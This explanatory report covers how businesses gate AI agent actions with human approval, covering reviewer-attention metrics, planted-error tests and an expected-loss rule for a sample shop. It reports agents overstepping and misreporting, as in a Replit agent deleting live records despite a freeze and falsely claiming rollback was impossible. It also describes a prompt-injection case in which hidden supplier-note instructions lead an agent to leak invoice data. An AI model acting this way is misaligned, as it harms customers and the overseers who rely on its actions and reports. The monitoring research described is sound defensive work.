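In a September 2026 working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, Hsu and colleagues propose a test of whether approval is real. They sort agents into tiers of autonomy. In the tier that requires approval, a person clears every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. For example, a loan agent in this tier collects credit and income data and fills in the application, but pauses before each change to the bank's records. An agent in the next tier up handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

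Under this scheme, a bank can place an agent in the approval tier only if the software prompts reviewers for approval and the logs show that they take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show reviewers accepting everything by reflex, the agent belongs in the more autonomous tier, whatever its settings. A risk committee that had allowed the agent only with human approval would then have to improve the review, add other controls or withdraw the agent.

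The number of human clicks is therefore a poor measure of safety. Hsu and colleagues consider an agent that can only read records less risky than one that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval, even if the read-only agent is unsupervised. Their comparison sets aside the sensitivity of the data. A careless click sends the money, and the bank may never get it back.

### What the approval log can reveal

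Approval latency, the time between a prompt and the decision, can show that a reviewer did not read the material. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word loan summary takes two minutes, so a reviewer who approves it after eight seconds cannot have read it all. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, because they may have been on the phone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the agent's work. A reviewer who spends the same 20 seconds on a routine refund and a complicated loan probably isn't examining the loan properly.

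Edits are stronger evidence of attention. Someone who corrects an account number must have looked at it. However, a reviewer can improve the tone of a customer letter and miss that it quotes the wrong interest rate. The edit rate also falls as the agent gets better, and some actions, such as releasing a prepared payment, leave the reviewer nothing to edit.

Like Claude Code's approval rate, a rejection rate doesn't show how many of the wrong proposals the reviewer stopped. A change in the rate within a single day can be more informative. If reviewers reject 3% of proposals in the morning and 1% in the afternoon, and the work is similar, the drop is unlikely to be due to a better agent.

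Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. A reviewer who opens the invoice for a $200,000 payment but not for a $200 one is checking riskier payments more closely, though the log doesn't show whether they understood the invoice. None of these figures will mean much if the prompt leaves out essential facts, so Hsu and colleagues also check whether it displays the affected resource and the consequence.

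Measuring sampled review quality requires a second person to re-examine some of the decisions. This can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody thought to test for, but it needs a large sample when mistakes are rare. If one approval in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no wrong approvals. The bank would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling large payments and new accounts more heavily would help, as long as the second reviewer consults the original documents rather than just rereading the agent's summary.

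Hsu and colleagues measure the handoff from an agent that calls a person only when it needs help. They ask whether the agent called at the right moment, how long the person took to respond and to understand the situation well enough to take over, and what the agent did in the meantime. Timing matters because even a careful decision is of little use if the payment has already left the bank.

### Planted errors

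A planted-error test measures the catch rate directly. The bank takes a plausible proposal and makes it materially wrong, for example by changing the account number on a supplier's payment. The proposal appears in the reviewer's normal queue, but the software blocks it from running even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's swapped permission prompt was a test of this kind.

Suppose a reviewer handles 50 proposals a day and the bank plants an error in one of every 200. Over 240 working days, the reviewer would see 60 planted errors. If they caught 48, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%, too wide a range for ranking employees. Twenty reviewers would together see about 100 planted errors a month, enough to track the team as a whole.

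Planting errors to test reviewers may also change how they behave. If one genuine proposal in 1,000 is wrong, planting an error in one of every 200 makes wrong proposals about six times as common. Reviewers who find errors more often may look harder, which would help them catch real errors too. But the bank could not assume that the catch rate would stay the same after the tests stopped.

A good score also shows only that reviewers catch the kinds of errors the bank planted. Reviewers who catch every altered account number may still approve a well-documented payment to a fake supplier. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. The bank should also count how often reviewers reject correct proposals, since this may rise once they expect planted errors.

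Tracking how reviewers work can harm them and make the measures less useful. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. If a bank rewards long review times, some reviewers will leave the window open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, and Hsu and colleagues call for safeguards against using the data to punish staff.

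### Amazon's case for fewer approvals

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, thinks companies should ask people to approve far fewer agent actions. He compares approval fatigue to the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually get used to warnings and exceptions that have no immediate consequences. Playtech.ro's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* reports that he would keep human approval for when it is absolutely necessary and rely more on narrow permissions. For example, an agent helping to update a database could inspect the configuration and propose changes, but would not have permission to delete the database.

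Brandwine combines these limits with "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. An employee whose agent brings down a system with a script of its own has to answer for the outage, even if they never approved the script. IBM also calls for human accountability at every stage, and warns that relying on a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering".

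Holding the person who deploys an agent responsible for the harm it causes gives them a reason to care about other people's losses. If they will have to answer for an outage that affects customers, they are more likely to restrict the agent before it starts. But this works only if they can foresee the harm. It also can't compensate for every loss, because no employee can repay a $5 million transfer.

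Amazon also introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after incidents that included lost orders, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had acted on bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal page. A person was already involved in that mistake, but a senior engineer might have caught it by knowing that the page was out of date.

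Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also includes human approval before code enters protected branches. These practices are consistent with Brandwine's view if such changes are among the moments when approval is necessary. Identifying those moments before an incident occurs is difficult.

### Reasons before approval

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want some approvals to take more thought. At high-stakes moments, the software would show reviewers a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before the agent could continue. In some cases, reviewers would also record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. A credit analyst might read an application and write "decline, income not verified" before learning that the agent recommended approval. The analyst would be less likely to adopt the agent's answer by default, and the bank would have a record of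 the disagreement.

A written reason gives an auditor something to check, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer thought carefully. Someone who has to write 100 reasons a day will probably start pasting the same sentence. Mitchell and colleagues base their proposals on research into automation and decision-making, but have not tested the full set on people supervising agents. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

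Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising automation weakens the skills that supervision requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators who rarely do a task themselves are badly prepared to take over when the machine fails. The evidence that agents have this effect is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of losing touch with their code and a study in which people who wrote essays with AI showed reduced brain connectivity. Writing an essay is different from checking a loan, so that study is weak evidence about bank reviewers.

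If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skills, fewer approvals could create a problem for Brandwine's approach. An analyst who sees three difficult loans a month will be less tired than one who sees 300, but may also be less able to judge them. They recommend that staff regularly do the work without AI. A bank would then have to pay analysts to assess some applications by hand, which would use up part of the savings from automation.

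Their views on routine approvals are much closer. Mitchell and colleagues also want limits on what an agent can do, so that people review only the decisions that need human judgement. Without such limits, their questions would take too long to answer. Brandwine's narrow permissions could keep the list of approvals short, and written reasons could make each decision more careful.

Brandwine's rule about responsibility does not specify who should approve the remaining actions. Mitchell and colleagues say the approver should not benefit from the approval. AWS documents one design in which the user approves an action within the application, and another in which the workflow pauses for a separate reviewer. For a large supplier payment, a bank could hold the employee who deployed the agent responsible for its permissions, but require approval from a colleague who has no stake in the purchase and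 can check the account number with the supplier.

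## Placing the gates for one agent

A bank can afford an independent approver for each large payment because the sums are high and there are few such payments. An online shop has smaller losses to prevent and less money for review. Suppose a shop's AI customer-service agent takes 400 actions a day. It reads orders, drafts replies, sends emails, issues refunds, changes prices and deletes accounts. One employee answers its approval prompts alongside other work. The figures for this shop are illustrative.

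### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. L counts only what remains after any undoing, and it includes losses to customers and other outsiders. An unchecked action has an expected loss of p × L. A reviewer who catches a share c of the wrong actions cuts this to p × (1 − c) × L, but the check itself has a cost, k. A check is therefore worth adding when:

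p × L > p × (1 − c) × L + k

Subtracting the remaining loss from both sides gives a shorter rule:

p × c × L > k

External effect, harm to others and reversibility all change L. A draft has no external effect, so a bad one does almost no harm until somebody sends it. Harm to others raises L by the full amount of the customers' losses. Reversibility lowers L, because if the shop can fully undo a mistake, it loses only the effort of undoing it. Evidence quality changes p, because an agent that has read the carrier's delivery record is less likely to refund the wrong person. Showing the reviewer the same record in the prompt can also raise c.

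DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule. Their agent hands a decision to a person if its chance of being wrong is above the cost of the person's labour divided by the cost of an error. For a $40 mistake and a $2 check, it would ask whenever the chance of a mistake was above 5%. This assumes that the person is always right. With a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes, the threshold rises to 6.25%. With one who catches 17%, as the paid testers did early in Anthropic's experiment, it rises to about 29%. A poor reviewer justifies fewer prompts, but the actions are just as dangerous, so the shop would have to make mistakes less likely or less costly some other way.

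*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) does include the reviewer's reliability. In its model, a senior agent takes over the work and may make a mistake the junior agent would have avoided. The shop's reviewer can only stop an action, so the equivalent mistake is refusing a correct refund, and k should include the cost of that mistake.

In the shop, a careful check takes two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. Another $1 covers the customer's wait and the occasional refusal of a correct action. So k is $2, as long as the prompt takes no attention from other checks.

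Attention is easy to leave out of k because the loss falls on other actions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, and prove that no rule that considers each task separately is optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other had average losses 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. These losses are mainly delays and interruptions, not missed dangers, but a safety prompt can use up attention in the same way.

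Turan's formula can express this attention cost in dollars. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of wrong actions during the first 25 prompts of the day, then two percentage points fewer with each further prompt, down to 20%. On a busy day, one unnecessary prompt in the morning makes the reviewer two points less likely to catch a mistake in each of 30 later actions. If those actions have an average expected loss of $10, the prompt costs 30 × 0.02 × $10 = $6 in missed mistakes, three times the other $2. On a day with only a few prompts, the catch rate stays at 80%, so the attention cost is zero.

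### Lowering the loss before adding prompts

A prompt prevents a loss only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Limits in the shop's own software apply to every action without taking up anyone's attention, so the shop should set them before it works out how many prompts it needs.

The simplest change is to split an action in two, such as saving a reply and sending it. The agent can then save replies without a gate, and the shop can decide separately which ones need a person's review. The software can also hold each outgoing email for ten minutes, but the delay helps only if something can stop the email in that time. For example, the software could check the order record again just before sending, and cancel the email if the parcel has arrived or the customer has written back.

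Recoverable deletion makes a larger difference. Erasing the wrong account might cost its owner and the shop $500 in lost gift-card credit, order history and warranties. Suppose the agent instead closes the account, and the software erases it 30 days later. If 99% of owners notice a wrongful closure in time and each restoration costs $5, the average loss per wrongful closure falls to about $10. If only 90% notice, it is about $55. Even then, if one closure in 100 is wrong, the expected loss is about $0.55 per closure, which is too low to justify a prompt.

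Spending limits prevent rare, very large mistakes. Suppose that one refund in 100 is wrong. Most wrong refunds cost $40, but in one out of ten the agent misplaces the decimal point and pays $4,000. The average wrong refund then costs $436, and p × c × L is about $3.50, enough to justify a prompt on every refund. If the payment software rejects anything over $50, the average falls below $40 and p × c × L falls to about 30 cents. AWS describes a rule that lets an agent process refunds only below $500. A limit closer to the size of ordinary refunds prevents more of the loss, but it also sends more of the larger refunds to a person.

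An undo command doesn't by itself make L small. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), full restoration is possible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent or its operator already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring can destroy someone else's work. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased the later edit in all eight trials that included one. A method that merged the versions kept later edits when they were in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged when they overlapped with the agent's edits.

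If the shop corrects a wrong price by restoring last night's price list, it will also wipe out every correct change made since. It should reset only that price to its earlier value, and only if nobody has changed it again. Once customers have paid a wrong price, it also fails the third condition, and their refunds are added to L.

An agent's account of what it can undo is unreliable. UT Austin's slides describe a July 2025 incident on Replit, a programming platform, in which an agent deleted live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes. The agent then said that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. That recovery was lucky, and a company that assumes it can restore data should test the procedure beforehand.

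Saving copies may not remove many prompts either. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack, automatic saving cut prompts from 1,904 to 1,903, because few of the recorded changes met the conditions for it.

### The gate for each action

With these limits in place, the shop could set its gates as follows.

| Action | Per day | External effect | Harm to others | Can the shop undo it? | Evidence | Gate |
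|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | 170 | None | None | Nothing to undo | Not needed | Run and log |
| Save a draft reply | 106 | None | None | Yes | Not needed | Run and log |
| Send a routine order update | 84 | Yes | Slight | No, only correct it | Strong: order record | Automated check and ten-minute delay |
| Refund up to $50 for a returned parcel | 24 | Yes | Slight | Rarely | Strong: carrier's scan | Spending limit |
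| Change a price by up to 5% | 6 | Yes | Some customers may overpay | Mostly | Strong: written pricing rule | Run and notify staff |
| Close an account, restorable for 30 days | 2 | Yes | Customer loses access | Yes | Strong: confirmed request | Run and notify the customer |
| Promise an exception to shop policy by email | 2 | Yes | Customer may rely on it | No | Mixed | One person |
| Refund up to $50 on an unverified claim | 4 | Yes | Slight | Rarely | Weak: customer's word | One person |
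| Change a price by more than 5% | 1 | Yes | Many customers may overpay | Partly | Mixed | One person |
| Erase an account immediately | 1 | Yes | Customer loses credit and records | No | Mixed | One person |
| Refund to a card that didn't pay for the order | Rare | Yes | Account owner may lose the money | No | Weak | Refuse |

The person sees eight prompts a day. The next table gives the numbers behind these choices, with c at 80% and k at $2. It leaves out reading and drafting, where a mistake does no harm until a later action uses it. The last column gives the value of p above which a prompt would be worth its cost.

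| Action | p | L | p × c × L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine order update | 1% | $5 | $0.04 | 50% |
| Refund for a returned parcel | 1% | $40 | $0.32 | 6.25% |
| Price change up to 5% | 2% | $25 | $0.40 | 10% |
| Restorable account closure | 1% | $10 | $0.08 | 25% |
| Promise of a policy exception | 10% | $80 | $6.40 | 3.1% |
| Refund on an unverified claim | 20% | $40 | $6.40 | 6.25% |
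| Price change over 5% | 5% | $400 | $16.00 | 0.6% |
| Immediate account erasure | 3% | $500 | $12.00 | 0.5% |

The two kinds of refund pay out the same amount through the same tool, and the shop can rarely recover either. When a customer returns a parcel, the carrier scans it and the software can check the scan. When a customer says that a parcel never arrived, the agent may have only the customer's word. This weaker evidence makes p 20 times as high, which is enough by itself to send this refund to a person.

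Routine emails stay out of the reviewer's queue only because software can check their facts. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its agent after it wrongly confirmed that a customer's price would more than double. The company had emailed the customer a new price that, because of a typo, was listed for 24 rolls instead of 48. A tired employee might have confirmed the error too. In the example shop, the software would take every price from the current price list and hold any email that gave a different one.

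It makes sense to refuse an action when allowing it with a prompt would cost more than the action saves. That cost is p × (1 − c) × L + k. A thief who has taken over a customer's account might ask for a refund to a different card, so let p be 30% and L $200. Allowing each such refund with a prompt would cost $12 in expected losses plus $2 for the prompt, or $14. An employee could instead handle the request by phone and confirm who owns the card, which takes 15 minutes and costs $7.50, so refusing the agent is cheaper. For the four actions that do get a prompt, the cost is between $3.60 and $6, so the agent should keep doing them if they would also take an employee 15 minutes.

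The refusal has to be a rule in the payment software. In the Replit incident, the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the software rejected the command.

UT Austin recommends two approvers for deleting data. Under the rule, an immediate erasure with one approver still has an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.2 × $500 = $3. A second approver who caught 80% of the remaining mistakes would save $2.40, slightly more than the $2 the check costs. If both approvers tended to miss the same things and the second caught only half, the check would save $1.50, less than it costs. One approver is reasonable for a single account, but a command that erased hundreds of accounts would easily justify two.

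### Four hundred prompts or eight

A more cautious shop might send all 400 actions to the reviewer. Without any prompts, the expected loss is $100 a day, and $83 of that comes from the eight actions that the table lists as needing a person. About 2.3 actions a day contain a costly error.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds for four kinds of approval prompt, so 30 seconds is a reasonable figure for each of the 400 quick checks. The reviewer spends two minutes on each of the eight. The comparison assumes a fresh reviewer catches 80% of mistakes in both cases, which favours the quick checks. The fatigue column uses the declining catch rate described above and assumes mistakes are spread evenly through the day.

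| Per day | 400 prompts, no fatigue | 400 prompts, with fatigue | Eight prompts, either assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer minutes | 200 | 200 | 16 |
| Average catch rate | 80% | 26% | 80% |
| Wrong actions caught | 1.84 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Expected loss left | $20 | $74 | $34 |
| Loss plus reviewer's pay | $120 | $174 | $42 |

If the reviewer never tires, 400 prompts catch twice as many mistakes but reduce losses by only another $14, because most of the extra catches are minor, such as a wrong delivery date in an email. They also cost $92 more in pay. If the reviewer does tire, 400 prompts are worse on every measure. In both cases, prompting on everything costs the shop more than the $100 it would lose with no prompts. These totals leave out delays to customers, which would make 400 prompts look even worse.

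This result depends on the reviewer being good at catching mistakes when fresh. If the reviewer caught only 17% of mistakes, the eight prompts would still leave $86 in expected losses, and six of the prompts (the four for refunds and the two for promises) would no longer be worth $2 each. The shop would do better to require a photo or a carrier's report before the agent could request a refund.

### How AWS would sort the same actions

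AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while the operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions need a person's approval.

Most of the shop's gates fit this scheme. The differences come from the word "or", which, read literally, would also require approval for the 84 routine updates and 24 returned-parcel refunds, because nobody can recall a sent email and the shop can rarely recover a refund. The reviewer would then see 116 prompts a day. With fatigue, the average catch rate would be about 40%, and the remaining expected loss would be $61 instead of $34. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has the same problem, because it classes any message to outsiders as irreversible and recommends that an agent never send one autonomously.

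AWS probably doesn't intend a prompt for every delivery update, since it also warns that uniform review slows routine work. A team could avoid those prompts by having irreversibility raise L, so that an irreversible action with a tiny loss can still run. The three tiers also don't account for weak evidence or include outright refusal. They would put both kinds of $40 refund in the same tier, although one is 20 times as likely to be wrong.

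The expected-loss rule doesn't cover what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. AWS recommends passing the request to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default after a set time. For the shop, the safe default is to leave the refund unpaid and tell the customer that someone will look at it.

### If the estimates are wrong

A shop that has just installed an agent can only guess at p and L, but its guesses only need to be accurate enough to put each action on the right side of the threshold. Vatsa and Eiers (2026) show this in *Bellman Language Models* with failed software tests, where an agent has to decide whether a code change caused the failure. Asking a person takes 15 minutes, ignoring a real fault loses two hours, and wrongly withdrawing the change loses one hour. The best choice is to ignore the failure if the probability of a real fault is below 0.125, withdraw the change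 if it is above 0.75, and ask a person in between. Estimating 0.3 when the probability is 0.5 does no harm, because the agent should ask a person in both cases, but estimating 0.8 when it is 0.7 makes the agent withdraw the change when it should ask.

In the shop, p would have to be at least five times the estimate before any unprompted action needed a prompt, and less than about a third of the estimate before any prompted action stopped needing one. If p and L were both twice the shop's estimates, the gates would stay the same. If both were half the estimates, the refunds on unverified claims and the promised exceptions would fall below the threshold, at $1.60 each. Keeping those six prompts would then waste only $2.40 a day, because a mistake near the threshold costs little in either direction.

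Rare disasters are a bigger problem because the shop's estimate of L could be off by a factor of 100. The shop can't easily estimate how often the agent will list a $900 laptop at $9, or how many people will buy one before anybody notices. If the software enforces a minimum price, the shop doesn't need that estimate.

Named classes also involve guesswork. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a list that classified tools by reversibility, and one of them then rated 148 of those tools with AI assistance. Only 75 ratings matched the list, and 67 were stricter than the list. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change.

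The agent's own confidence is a poor source for p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. One model's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In a simulated coding task, Vatsa and Eiers put a model's probability estimates into a fixed calculation, and the resulting decisions were as good as those based on the true values. The model did worse when it chose each step itself. A team with no records could therefore start from a model's rough estimates, but it should apply the rule in software rather than let the agent decide when to ask.

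### Harmless steps that add up

Each action in the table has its own gate, but several permitted actions can add up to something the shop would never allow. Ten price cuts of 5% lower a price by 40%. A customer who claims ten missing parcels at $40 each receives $400 without exceeding the $50 limit. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa recounts a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot reportedly spent an hour raising a customer's discount, step by step, to 80%. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled.

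Such a chain can raise p or L. Nine earlier claims make the tenth more likely to be false, and another small price cut has a much larger L if the price is already below what the shop paid. The shop can account for this by setting limits on totals. For example, it could compare each new price with the price at the start of the week, and count all of a customer's refunds over 90 days.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes rules of this kind, including a cap on the total amount transferred, a maximum number of calls and a waiting period between calls. With a cap of 3,000 over five minutes, the software allows two transfers of 1,000 but denies a third because it would bring the total to the cap. AWS warns that these totals cover only one session, so anyone who can start a new session can reset them. A customer can open a new chat at any time, so the shop has to keep its totals in the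 payment system, under the customer's account.

Totals don't help when the danger lies in what the agent has read. Waghmare and Sufi tested a stricter rule, under which an agent that has read data needs approval for any later action in the session that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have triggered an approval prompt for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. It added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs. However, it caught the 11 extra cases only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak, and the recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the action. For the shop, a similar rule would let emails containing personal data go only to the address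 on that customer's account.

Hossain and colleagues study a case that is harder to write as a limit. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

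The researchers built a monitor that records what each file came from. They compared four prompts in a study of 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
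| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When the danger depended on how several steps were connected, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either arrangement. The volunteers expected trouble far more often than the shop's reviewer would, so real catch rates would probably be lower.

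The monitor also worked when it could block actions itself, without a person. The number of test runs in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. When parts of the record were missing and the monitor blocked anything it couldn't trace, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finished. The researchers suggest sending those uncertain cases to a person and telling them what is missing.

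### What the approval prompt must show

Hossain and colleagues propose that a prompt repeat the user's original restriction word for word, show the exact action, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and link every claim to a record. For one of the shop's unverified refunds, a prompt that follows this advice might read:

> Refund $40 to the card that paid for order 20517. The customer says the parcel never arrived. The carrier recorded a delivery yesterday at 2:10 p.m. No photo of the delivery is available. This would be the customer's third refund for a missing parcel since June, $120 in total. The shop can't recover the money once it is paid. The shop's policy is "Refund a missing parcel only after the carrier has confirmed the loss."

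A reviewer can answer this in well under two minutes, or open the carrier's record if the delivery scan looks doubtful. The line about the missing photo matters because without it, the reviewer could assume that somebody had checked. The software should fill in every line from the shop's records, since an agent that has misunderstood the case will also describe it wrongly.

AWS suggests including the agent's reasoning in the request. That reasoning can be persuasive even when it is wrong, so the shop could put it behind a link to let the reviewer see the facts first.

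### Revising the gates from logs

For each action, the shop should log the details, the evidence available at the time, the gate, and any decision and its timing. It also has to add what happened later, such as a customer's complaint, a restored account or a parcel that turned up after a refund, because it can't estimate p without these outcomes.

Estimates of p improve quickly for frequent actions. The agent makes about 720 returned-parcel refunds a month. If seven turn out to be wrong, p is probably between 0.4% and 2%, well below the 6.25% at which a prompt would be worth adding. Immediate erasures happen only 30 times a month, and p could be as high as 10% even after a month without a mistake, so one good month isn't enough reason to remove that prompt. To measure c, the shop would need planted-error tests.

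Refusals can show how to make a prompt unnecessary. If the reviewer keeps refusing refunds because there is no photo of the damage, the agent should ask the customer for one before it requests approval. Suppose this cuts p from 20% to 5%. The value of the reviewer's check falls to 0.05 × 0.8 × $40 = $1.60, less than its $2 cost, so the refund can move to an automated check that the photo exists and matches the order. If this worked for all four unverified refunds, half the day's prompts would disappear.

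The shop can test a new rule before enforcing it. AWS lets a company run a policy in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. Two weeks of these logs would show how many prompts a $30 refund limit would add, and whether the limit would have stopped any refunds that later proved wrong.

Gates also need to become heavier when conditions change. In December, a wrong price might reach ten times as many customers before anyone corrects it. L for a small price change would then rise from $25 to $250, and p × c × L would rise from 40 cents to $4. That month, the six small price changes a day would need a person's approval, so the reviewer would have 14 prompts a day instead of eight.
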